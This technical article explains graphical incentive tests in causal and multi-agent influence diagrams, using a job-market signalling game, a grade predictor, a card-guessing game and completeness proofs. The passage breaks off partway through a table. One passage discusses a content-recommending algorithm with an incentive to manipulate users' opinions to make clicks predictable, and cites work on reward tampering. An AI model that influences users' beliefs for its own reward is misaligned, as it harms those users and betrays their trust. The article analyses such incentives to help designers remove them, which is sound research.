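# Incentive Criteria in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams under Nash Equilibrium

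## Decisions, games and the diagrams that represent them

An incentive criterion is a test on the diagram of a decision problem. The diagram has a node for each variable that bears on the decision and arrows for the direct dependences between them. The test uses only the arrows to identify the variables that a decision-maker could gain from observing, responding to or controlling. This is useful because the test can give an answer before anyone has measured any probabilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used such tests to ask, for example, whether a model that predicts students' grades for a university has an incentive to treat applicants differently by gender or race.

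Those tests concern one agent in an environment whose workings stay fixed. Many environments contain other agents with their own objectives, who change their behaviour when circumstances change. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents such a situation. The standard assumption is that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Researchers have extended only part of the single-agent theory to this setting.

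### Reading dependence off a graph

Both kinds of influence diagram build on the Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows never form a loop. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. Any node that can be reached from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability that the variables take a particular set of values.

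A textbook example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, retells, has five variables: the season, whether a sprinkler is on, whether rain falls, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from season to sprinkler and from season to rain, from both of these to wet, and from wet to slippery. The joint probability is then

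P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet).

The missing arrows convey much of the diagram's content. There is no arrow from season to slippery because the season affects how slippery the ground is only through whether the ground is wet.

d-separation is a test on such a graph for whether one variable can carry information about another, given what an observer already knows. One traces every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then looks at how the arrows meet at each node along the way.

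- In a **chain**, such as rain → wet → slippery, information flows until someone observes the middle node. News of rain makes a slippery pavement more likely, but to a person who already knows that the pavement is wet, the rain adds nothing.
- In a **fork**, such as sprinkler ← season → rain, the two outer variables share a parent. A running sprinkler hints at a dry season and so at less rain. Once the season is known, the hint is worthless.
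- A **collider**, such as sprinkler → wet ← rain, works the other way round. The path is closed by default, and observing the middle node opens it. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, rain becomes the likely explanation. Observing a descendant of the collider has the same effect, since a slippery pavement is evidence of a wet one.

A set of observed variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. So the season d-separates sprinkler from rain, but the season and the slipperiness together do not.

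Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z, whatever numbers are in the probability tables. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z for some choice of numbers, but not necessarily for the actual ones. Graphical criteria for incentives work similarly. A criterion is sound if the incentives it rules out never occur, and complete if each incentive it allows occurs for some choice of numbers, though perhaps not in the game at hand.

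### From one decision-maker to several

An influence diagram adds an agent to a network like this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws chance variables as circles, decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds. Chance variables work as they do in a Bayesian network. A decision variable has no probability table until the agent supplies one by choosing how to act. A utility variable is a number determined by the values of its parents, and it has no outgoing arrows. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its utility variables.

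Arrows into a decision are information links, usually dotted, that show which variables the agent observes before choosing. If the agent cannot observe a variable, no link runs from it to the decision.

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the applied study of hard choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and credit it with replacing awkward work on decision trees with a single diagram. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) puts the first use in 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The model was meant to measure the value of the information the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting, and the region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. The original manuscript, a 1981 technical report, was hard to find for more than two decades, until the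 journal *Decision Analysis* published it in the special issue that Horvitz (2005) introduced in *From the Guest Editor…*.

To turn an influence diagram into a game, one gives each decision and each utility variable an owner. The decision analyst Ross Shachter had seen the possibility by 1986, but little came of it until Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, defined the MAID. Their definition has three ingredients:

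- a set of agents;
- a directed graph without loops, whose nodes divide into chance, decision and utility variables, with every decision and utility variable belonging to one agent;
- a probability table for each chance variable and a payoff function for each utility variable.

Koller and Milch wanted to make equilibria easier to compute. A game that unfolds over time is usually drawn as a tree, with a branch for every move by a player or by chance, and such trees quickly become unmanageable. In one of their examples, n landowners along a new road each decide what to build. Each owner has some private information about the plot and can see only what stands immediately to the north. The MAID grows in proportion to n, because no decision has more than three parents, whereas the tree grows exponentially. With four owners and three possible values per variable, the tree has 6,561 endpoints, and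 the table of all combinations of pure strategies has about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. By using the graph to break the game into small pieces, Koller and Milch found an equilibrium for 34 owners in about an hour and twenty minutes. In the 2003 journal version, they made the more general complaint that the traditional forms "obscure much of the structure of real-world games".

MAIDs can be a poor fit for asymmetric games, where the available choices or information depend heavily on what happened earlier. A game tree omits the branches that cannot occur, and Koller and Milch conceded that a naive MAID for such a game could be exponentially larger than the tree. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) later gave a conversion from any tree to a MAID of at most the same size in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, but they granted that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better.

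### The job market game

One small game illustrates most of the important ideas here. It is a variation on the economist Michael Spence's model of job-market signalling. Hammond and colleagues use it throughout their work on causal games, as does Fox.

A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The firm wants to hire hard workers, but its automated hiring system has data only on education, not temperament.

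The worker gets 5 for a job, and going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. In the table, the worker's payoff comes first and the firm's second.

| Worker | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, attends university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
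| Hard-working, does not attend | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, attends university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, does not attend | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

University teaches nothing of use to the firm in this model. Its only possible value to the firm is as a sign of temperament.

The MAID has five nodes. T is the worker's temperament, a chance variable. D₁ is the worker's decision about university and D₂ the firm's decision about hiring, while U₁ and U₂ are their utilities. Seven arrows connect them:

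- T → D₁ and D₁ → D₂ are information links. The worker knows the temperament, and the firm sees the education.
- T, D₁ and D₂ each have an arrow into U₁, because the worker's payoff depends on all three.
- T and D₂ each have an arrow into U₂.

The MAID also shows two facts through missing arrows. It has no arrow from T to D₂ because the firm cannot observe temperament, and none from D₁ to U₂ because the firm does not care about education for its own sake. Hammond and colleagues point out that a reader of the game tree has to work out both facts by inspecting which positions the firm cannot tell apart and comparing payoffs across endpoints. The tree also needs four nodes for the firm's decision, where the MAID has one.

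d-separation already gives some results. D₁ d-separates T from D₂: the chain through D₁ is blocked, and every other path runs through D₁ as a fork or into a utility variable as a collider. An outsider who knows that a worker went to university therefore learns nothing more about temperament from hearing that the firm made an offer. Education and the firm's utility, on the other hand, remain connected even given the hiring decision, through the fork D₁ ← T → U₂. That fork is the graphical trace of signalling.

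The game also shows that an open path in the graph means only that one variable may be informative about another. Suppose the outsider knows the education and also observes U₂, a collider between T and D₂. Observing U₂ opens the path, so the hiring decision could now be informative about temperament. With the payoffs above it is not, because the firm's four possible payoffs all differ and each one already reveals both variables. If hiring a lazy worker and rejecting a hard-working one both gave the firm a payoff of −1, that payoff would leave two possibilities open, and learning whether the firm made an offer would reveal the worker's temperament.

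### Policies and Nash equilibrium

A decision rule gives the probability that an agent picks each action at one decision, for every combination of values it might observe there. The firm's decision rule gives one probability of hiring a graduate and another of hiring a non-graduate. A policy is all the decision rules of one agent. In the job market game, each agent has a single decision, so its policy is one decision rule. In the example with which Koller and Milch introduced MAIDs, Alice first decides whether to poison a neighbour's tree that blocks her view and later whether to build a patio, so her policy consists of two decision rules. A policy profile, written π, holds one policy for each agent.

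Since a decision rule has the same form as a probability table, a policy profile fills in exactly the tables that a MAID lacks and turns it into an ordinary Bayesian network. For values x of the chance variables, d of the decisions and u of the utilities, the joint distribution under π is

P(x, d, u; π) = ∏ P(v | pa(V)) × ∏ π(d | pa(D)).

The first product runs over all chance and utility variables V and the second over all decision variables D, and pa( ) stands for the values of a variable's parents. In the job market game the formula becomes

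P(t, d₁, d₂, u₁, u₂; π) = P(t) × π₁(d₁ | t) × π₂(d₂ | d₁) × P(u₁ | t, d₁, d₂) × P(u₂ | t, d₂).

An agent's expected utility (EU) under π is the expected sum of its own utility variables in this network. In one profile, for example, the worker attends university only if hard-working, and the firm hires only graduates. Half the time the worker is hard-working, attends and gets the job, so the worker receives 4 and the firm 3. The other half of the time the worker is lazy and doesn't attend, the firm makes no offer, and both receive 0. The worker's expected utility is therefore 2 and the firm's is 1.5.

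A policy is a best response if the agent has no better one, given the policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every agent plays a best response at once. For each agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ open to it,

EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else.

The profile just described fails the condition. The firm cannot gain by changing its policy, because under the worker's policy every graduate is hard-working and every non-graduate is lazy. But a lazy worker who also went to university would get the job and receive 3 instead of 0. By always attending, the worker raises expected utility from 2 to 3.5, and if the firm keeps hiring graduates, its expected utility falls from 1.5 to 0.5. An analyst who fixed the worker's original decision rule and treated D₁ as a chance variable would have a valid single-agent influence diagram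 for the firm, but would miss the worker's incentive to deviate and its effect on the firm.

Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not specify how agents reach an equilibrium, or which one they reach if there are several, as in the job market game. It also allows empty threats, plans that an agent would not want to carry out if the moment came. For that reason, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), which models a state trying to deter a hostile one, uses subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium that remains one in every part of the game that can be solved separately. Plain Nash equilibrium is still a common starting point. For example, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts Koller and Milch's definition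 for groups of learning agents.

### What a causal reading of the arrows adds

So far, an arrow between two chance variables does not have to represent a cause. The arrows in a Bayesian network encode which variables are independent of which, and they could often point the other way. For example, if the only variables are rain and a wet pavement, P(rain) × P(wet | rain) and P(wet) × P(rain | wet) are the same distribution. The arrow can therefore point from the wet pavement to rain, even though hosing down the pavement does not cause rain.

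Heckerman and Shachter (2013) pointed out in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, which dates from 1995, that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer does not by itself show that quitting helps, since a genetic predisposition to both could produce it. They argued that an ordinary influence diagram is not enough to represent causal dependence. The agent's decisions count as interventions on the world, but the arrows among the remaining variables may represent only association. Everitt and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the arrows are causal and call the diagrams causal influence diagrams.

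The assumption is that each variable's table describes a separate mechanism, which one could alter without changing the others. One can therefore set a variable X to a value x from outside, written do(X = x), by deleting the arrows into X, fixing its value and keeping every other table the same. This can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

Hammond and colleagues extended this to games in 2023. A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal network in this sense whatever decision rules the agents choose. The graph of the job market game stays the same, but it now supports a new kind of question.

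In the profile where only hard workers attend university and the firm hires only graduates, the worker's expected utility given attendance depends on whether attendance is observed or forced. If we observe that the worker attended, the worker must be hard-working, and the expected utility is 4. If someone forces the worker to attend, the intervention cuts the link from T to D₁, so attendance is no longer evidence of temperament. The worker is then lazy with probability 1/2, and the expected utility is 3.5.

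That second figure holds the firm's decision rule fixed. This is right if the firm learns of the compulsion too late to reconsider, but if it learns in time, it may change its rule and the figure may be wrong. A single-agent model has no rival whose policy could change in response.

Some questions ask what would have happened had events gone differently, such as whether a worker without a degree would have got the job with one. For these, Hammond and colleagues define structural causal games, which move all randomness into separate background variables, so that an analyst can change a decision while holding those variables fixed. Not every incentive analysis needs this much causal structure. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on the value of information hold without any causal assumption. Their response and instrumental control incentives, however, compare outcomes with and without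 an intervention, so they have no meaning on a graph whose arrows represent only correlations.

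## The four incentive tests for a single agent

Everitt and colleagues defined four incentive concepts for causal influence diagrams with one agent and one decision, and gave a graphical criterion for each. A variable has value of information if the agent can gain from observing it, and value of control if the agent could gain from setting it. There is a response incentive on a variable if the agent cannot act optimally without responding to it, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision can change its utility by affecting that variable. Value of information and value of control are old concepts from decision analysis, while the other two were new.

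Their grade predictor can illustrate all four. In its diagram, a student's race affects which high school the student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the university grade:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision, and accuracy is the utility. Information links run from high school and gender into the decision. Gender has no other arrows because the example assumes it doesn't affect grades.

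The diagram has no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Students come from two racial groups of equal size. School A takes 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and everyone else goes to school B. Grades are high or low. 80% of students from A get a high grade, but only 30% of those from B do. Accuracy is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

### Value of information

Write D for the decision and U for the sum of the agent's utility variables. The value of information of a variable X is

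max E[U] with the link X → D − max E[U] without it,

where the agent chooses its best policy separately for each case. A predictor that sees the school predicts a high grade for A and a low one for B, and is right 75% of the time. A predictor that doesn't see it does best by always predicting a high grade, and is right 55% of the time. The school's value of information is therefore 0.20. X must not be a descendant of D, or the added link would create a loop.

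For the graphical criterion, let Pa(D) be the variables the agent observes and U_D the utility variables that are descendants of D. If the link X → D is missing, we add it. The diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is d-connected to U_D given D and the other observations ({D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X}).

An observation that fails this test is nonrequisite, and so is its information link. Gender fails the test because the predicted grade and high school are both given. Conditioning on the predicted grade blocks the chain from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is also a collider between gender and high school, so conditioning on it opens a path from gender through high school towards the actual grade, but conditioning on high school blocks that path.

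*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to apply the value of information test by hand. The reader marks D and all observations other than X, then starts from a utility variable downstream of D and moves backwards along the arrows without passing through a marked node. At any unmarked node the reader may turn and go forwards, and on reaching a marked node while going forwards the reader may turn back. If such a route reaches X, the test allows X to have value of information.

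The test also covers variables that the agent can't observe. In the example, the grade has a value of information of 0.25, since a predictor that saw it would always be right. An agent may try to infer such a variable from what it can see. In the 2019 paper's example, a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness would benefit from knowing the user's physical activity, but sees only a step count. An estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone adds nothing, so its link to the decision is nonrequisite.

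### Response incentives

As in a structural causal game, all randomness comes from background variables ε. Let D(ε) be the decision under a given policy, and D_x(ε) the decision under the same policy and background values after an intervention sets X to x. The policy responds to X if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

The policy stays fixed here, so a change in X can affect the decision only through what the agent observes. Deleting all nonrequisite information links from the diagram gives its minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D.

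Race passes this test because it affects which high school a student attends, even though race is not an input to the predictor. With the numbers above, changing a student's race would change the school that some students attend, and therefore their predicted grade. Gender is an input but does not pass the test.

A decision rule is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if changing the attribute would not change the probabilities of the decisions for any individual. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An unfair policy is possible whenever the attribute is an ancestor of the decision, as race and gender both are here, but the objective can make unfairness necessary for optimal performance only in the case of race.

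### Value of control

X has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where π is the agent's policy and g is a new rule for X that the agent may choose. The rule can use only the parents that X already has. If the predictor could send every student to school A, it could reach 80% accuracy instead of 75%. If it could give every student the same grade, it could reach 100%.

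The definition lets the agent choose a rule, not just a fixed value, because some variables are useful only for the information they carry. Fixing the step count at a constant would make it useless to the calorie recommender, but a firmware update that made the count more accurate could help.

A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility variable. The path may pass through D, as for the step count, or avoid it, as for physical activity.

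A variable with value of information often has value of control too, but the 2019 paper adds two variables to the fitness example that each have only one. Seeing dirty gym clothes could improve the recommendation because they are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them by other means would not make anyone fitter. The tracker's designer has only value of control. A more skilled designer could have built a better tracker, but a system that already knows the firmware learns nothing more from knowing about the designer.

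Value of control is too broad to predict behaviour well, because it can hold for variables the agent has no way to influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if none of its moves could make the opponent resign.

### Instrumental control incentives

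The fourth concept covers only what the agent can affect through its decision. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision still determined everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some set of observations pa(D) with positive probability and some alternative decision d give

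E[U_{X_d} | pa(D)] ≠ E[U | pa(D)].

This wording follows Carey and colleagues, who state explicitly that the condition needs to hold only for some d and some observations. The 2021 definition is the same in substance but is stated for a given set of observations. In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility.

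The criterion is that the graph contains a directed path from D through X to a utility variable. Deleting nonrequisite links doesn't affect whether such a path exists, because those links lead into D, the only decision, and a path that starts at D can't return to it.

In the grade example only accuracy passes, so the 2021 paper's other example is more informative. An algorithm uses a model of a user's original opinions to choose which posts to show them, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions. Every variable except the decision admits value of control, but only the later opinions and the clicks admit an instrumental control incentive, because the algorithm can't change the original opinions or the model of them. The algorithm might, for example, show posts that provoke strong emotions to make the user's clicks easier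 to predict.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The influenced opinions then have no path to utility, so the incentive to influence them disappears. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If the training data already reflect changes in opinion caused by earlier posts, the incentive can return.

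The definition of an instrumental control incentive leaves out side effects. An optimal policy might always shift a user's opinions in one direction without the agent gaining anything from the shift, and there would then be no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore uses a broader notion of an incentive to influence. A designer worried about harm to users has reason to count side effects too, but they don't show which variables the agent gains by influencing. An instrumental control incentive is also not the same as an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, although it proves that the two concepts share the same graphical criteria.

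### All the variables of the grade example

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Education | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Grade | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Accuracy | Not defined | Not defined | Possible | Possible |

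Race has no value of information because the predictor already observes the school, and race is related to grades only through the school. But every optimal policy may still treat students differently because of their race, so value of information is a poor test of fairness by itself.

The 2021 paper's remedy is to hide the high school from the predictor. This leaves no requisite observation, so no variable has a response incentive. With the numbers above, accuracy falls from 75% to 55%. But race now has value of information, because a predictor that saw it could reach 60%. If another input turned out to be correlated with race, the predictor could use it as a proxy, and the unfairness could return.

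### Why the tests are sound

The soundness proofs for the tests that use nonrequisite links rely on the fact that some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation. We can construct such a policy from any optimal policy by picking one possible set of values for the nonrequisite observations and having the agent always act as if it had seen those values. The new policy is just as good as the old one because, given the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones are independent of all the utility that the decision can affect.

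It follows that a nonrequisite observation has no value of information. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D, the new policy doesn't respond to X, so not every optimal policy does. The argument for value of control is similar. Whatever rule the agent chooses for X, it still has an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If X has no directed path to utility after the links from those observations to D are removed, the choice of rule doesn't affect expected utility.

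The instrumental control test depends only on directed paths. If there is no directed path from D to X, the decision can't change X, and if there is none from X to utility, changing X has no effect on utility. In either case, the two sides of the definition are equal.

### Why the tests are complete

A proof of completeness for value of information must show more than that X is d-connected to utility, because a d-connected variable can be dependent on utility without ever changing which decision is best. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in Nielsen and Jensen's attempted 1999 proof and closed it by explicitly constructing a model.

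In the simplest case, a path without colliders runs from X to utility. Let X be a fair coin flip and let the decision be a choice, each with values +1 and −1, and let utility be their product. An agent that sees the coin copies it and gets 1, while an agent that doesn't see it gets 0 on average.

The construction is more complicated when the path has colliders. In the path X → O ← S → U, the agent observes O. Let X and S be independent fair coins with values +1 or −1, let O = X × S, and let U = S × D. An agent that sees both X and O can multiply them to recover S, since X × X × S = S. It then sets D = S and gets a utility of 1. An agent that sees only O learns nothing about S, because O is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever S is, so its expected utility is 0. For a path with more colliders, the agent multiplies more observations together.

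The other completeness proofs adapt these models:

- For a response incentive, X is a switch upstream of the coin signal that the agent sees. The signal is X times the coin, and X is normally 1. Setting X to 0 erases the signal, after which no policy can match the coin. The decision must then change in at least some cases.
- For value of control along a path through D, the switch is normally at 0, so the agent gains by setting it to 1. If the path avoids D, every variable on it copies the one before, X is normally 0, and the agent gains 1 by setting X to 1.
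- For an instrumental control incentive, every variable on the path from D to utility copies the one before. The optimal decision is 1 and yields 1. If X took the value it would have had under the decision 0, utility would be 0.

### What a positive result means

The numbers in a real case may differ from those chosen for these constructions, and the incentive may then be absent.

Suppose 60% of students from school B get a high grade, instead of 30%. The best policy now predicts a high grade for everyone and is right 70% of the time, whether or not it sees the school. The graph is unchanged and the school is still informative about grades, but it has no value of information, and neither school nor race has a response incentive.

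Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that graphical tests can overestimate incentives in this way, but suggested that the problem might be rare. Christopher Meek had shown that d-connected variables are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities, and they thought his result could probably be adapted to incentives. The grade example counts against the problem being rare for value of information, because its conclusion holds for any two success rates above 50%.

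A negative result is therefore much stronger than a positive one, which leaves open whether the incentive exists and how strong it is. Measuring its strength takes a different kind of theory. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines the value of information as a ratio instead of a difference. In one of its examples, a buyer is deciding whether to buy a used car that may be a lemon. The best action is to buy if the car is good and decline if it is a lemon, and a theorem implies from this conflict that perfect information has a value of 2. The ratio is also 2 in the simple case where the two possibilities are equally likely and the buyer gains only from the right choice, because inspecting the car raises the chance of choosing correctly from one half to one.

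The tests also assume that the analyst knows the causal diagram, including which variables the agent observes, and that its structure stays the same whatever happens. They further assume that the agent chooses an optimal policy, which real systems often don't. Everitt and colleagues defend the optimality assumption as a limiting case that shows what increasingly capable agents strive towards.

The environment must also stay fixed. Under the definitions of value of information and value of control, the agent can choose a new policy after the hypothetical change, but every other variable keeps its old probability table, even if it represents a rival's behaviour.

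### Several decisions by one agent

One decision is enough to model a classifier, or the choice of an entire policy at the start of a longer task, but many agents act repeatedly and learn new things along the way. Everitt and colleagues mention two shortcuts for these agents in their Alignment Forum post. An analyst can hold the policies at all but one decision fixed, though this ignores that the agent might revise its later behaviour too. The analyst can also treat the choice of all the decision rules as a single decision, but the analysis then no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

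*MONA* (2025) applies the instrumental control test to one action at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximize reward over many steps, so it can have a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper's alternative optimizes only the immediate reward and an approval score for the current step, so it can have control incentives only on those two quantities and the state that directly follows the action.

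A more general approach is to extend the tests themselves, as *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does for value of information. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find an optimal decision rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To check this, one adds a parent Πᵢ to each decision Dᵢ to represent its decision rule. For each Dᵢ, the parents added to earlier decisions must be d-separated from the utility downstream of Dᵢ, given Dᵢ and its observations. This condition holds for any agent that remembers all its past actions and observations, and for some agents that forget.

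In a soluble diagram, we remove nonrequisite links one at a time until none is left, since each removal can make another link nonrequisite. The order doesn't affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the removed links never carry valuable information. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that if a link from a chance variable to a decision survives, the variable has positive value of information for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

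The coin construction isn't enough to prove this, because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose the agent sees a coin X at both D and D′, and D can affect utility only through D′. If the agent gets utility only for matching D′ to X, it can copy X at D′ and doesn't need to see X at D.

The solution is to give D′ another task. Let Q be two random bits. D selects one of them, and D′ sees the position and value of that bit. D′ must then name a position and state the bit at that position. The agent gets 1 if the stated bit is correct and another 1 if the named position matches the coin. The agent can be certain of getting 2 only if D selects the position that matches the coin, so D has to see the coin. If D can't see it, the agent can expect at most 1.75, because half the time D selects the right position by luck, and otherwise D′ names the right position and guesses the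 bit. For longer sequences of decisions, the proof arranges tasks like these in a tree and solves them from the last decision back to the first.

In one of the paper's applications, a human suggests an action to a robot at each step. If the human's policy is fixed, the criterion implies that each suggestion can give the robot valuable information about its reward.

The theorem doesn't cover links from one decision to another, and the test is incomplete for them. Suppose the only links are D → D′, D → U and D′ → U, where U is the agent's utility. The link D → D′ passes the test, but the agent can settle on its best value of D in advance, so it doesn't need to observe D when choosing D′.

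Remembering an action can be valuable if the action carries information. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give an example in which the agent sees a coin at its first decision but not at its second. It gets 1 if its second action matches the coin. If it can see its first action when it makes the second decision, it can use the first action to record the coin and always match it; otherwise it matches half the time. The diagram is insoluble because the best rule for the second decision depends on whether the first action copied the coin or reversed it.

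In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim gave a more powerful test for insoluble diagrams, which can show that some observations are useless. Nobody had shown whether it finds every useless observation. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary in a broad class of diagrams. In these diagrams, every decision can affect the outcome, every observation passes the one-decision test, and the condition fails for every observation. Any observation in such a diagram can be valuable for some choice of parameters.

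They could not prove the same for the remaining conditions. The usual proof strategy is to design a task that the agent can't complete without a particular observation. In some insoluble diagrams, the agent can encode that observation's value in its other actions, while those actions still serve their purpose, and recover it later. A complete criterion was still an open problem in 2024, and no solution seems to have appeared since. For several decisions, the complete result therefore covers only value of information from chance variables in soluble diagrams. Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives, value of control, instrumental control incentives and the extension to several agents for future work.

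## What the single-agent tests miss when a rival adapts

An analyst can apply the single-agent tests to a game by treating the rival as part of the environment. The analyst fixes the rival's decision rule, perhaps at an estimate from past behaviour, and redraws the rival's decision as a chance variable, which leaves an influence diagram for one agent.

This shortcut is exact for some questions. For instance, we can check whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium by solving one single-agent problem per player, with everyone else's policy held fixed. But value of information and value of control concern a change to the game, and the rival may respond to that change with a different policy.

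The shortcut still works if the rival can't learn of the change. Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, imagine a poker player who pays someone to hold up a mirror behind the opponent's back. As long as the opponent suspects nothing, the player should plan against the opponent's old policy. The shortcut also works if the rival's best policy doesn't depend on the change, for example because one action is best for the rival whatever the agent knows or does.

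One can check the shortcut's answer by finding the agent's best policy in the changed game against the rival's old policy, then asking whether the rival could now gain by switching. If not, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the changed game, and the shortcut's answer is correct for that equilibrium, though there may be others. The check fails in both example games below.

### A card game

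A dealer draws a card that is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets 2, whether or not they are right. If the guesses differ, the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets 0.

Suppose neither player sees the card, so player 1's guess carries no information about it. Player 2 gets 2 by copying the guess and an average of 3 by naming the other colour, which is right half the time. So player 2 contradicts player 1, and each expects 3 in every Nash equilibrium.

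Player 1 now sees the card before guessing. In the shortcut, player 2's guess is a chance variable that always takes the opposite colour to player 1's. The card has an arrow directly into player 1's utility, so under the graphical test it can have value of information. Player 1 names the true colour, player 2 names the other colour, and player 1 gets 6 every time. Seeing the card therefore appears to be worth 6 − 3 = 3.

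Under these policies, however, player 2 always gets 0 and could get 2 by copying. If player 2 knows that player 1 sees the card, both players get exactly 2 in every Nash equilibrium. To prove this, let q(red) and q(black) be the probabilities that player 2 contradicts a guess of red and a guess of black. When the card is red, player 1 expects

- 2(1 − q(red)) + 6q(red) = 2 + 4q(red) from saying red;
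- 2(1 − q(black)) + 0 = 2 − 2q(black) from saying black.

Telling the truth is better for player 1 by 4q(red) + 2q(black) when the card is red, and by 4q(black) + 2q(red) when it is black. If either probability is above zero, both differences are positive, and player 1's only best response is to always tell the truth. But against a truthful player 1, player 2 gets 2 by copying and 0 by contradicting, so player 2 should never contradict. Both probabilities must therefore be zero in any equilibrium, which means player 2 always copies and both players get 2.

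In one such equilibrium, player 1 always tells the truth. In others, player 1 sometimes lies, but each guess must be right at least two-thirds of the time, or player 2 would do better by contradicting it.

The equilibrium value of seeing the card is therefore 2 − 3 = −1. Player 2 also loses 1.

With one agent, information can't have negative value. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* explains that an agent with no use for some data can simply ignore it. Player 1 can't avoid the harm this way, because player 2 has no reason to believe a promise to ignore the card. If player 2 believed the promise and went back to contradicting, player 1 would get 3 on average by keeping it and 6 by breaking it.

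The peeking hurts player 1 because player 2 knows about it. If player 1 could look in secret, the shortcut's +3 would be correct. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) makes the general point that what matters in such games is "interactive knowledge rather than simply knowledge per se".

Player 2's suspicion that player 1 has seen the card can have the same effect as knowing it. Suppose player 2 assigns probability s to player 1 having seen the card, and expects player 1 to tell the truth if so and guess at random if not. Player 1's guess is then right with probability (1 + s)/2, so contradicting it has an expected payoff of 3(1 − s). Contradicting is better than copying only if s is below 1/3.

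If the players repeat the game with new cards, a truthful player 1 can't hide the peeking for long. Each time player 2 contradicts player 1 and loses, the odds that player 1 is peeking double. If player 2 initially thinks there is a 1% chance of peeking, that rises to 39% after six straight losses, and player 2 should then start copying.

### A published relative of the card game

*The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* (Ponssard, 1974) describes two firms launching a new product in a market that may be good or bad. The leader sets a high or low price, which the follower sees before setting its own. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

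| Market and leader's price | Follower sets low price | Follower sets high price |
|---|---|---|
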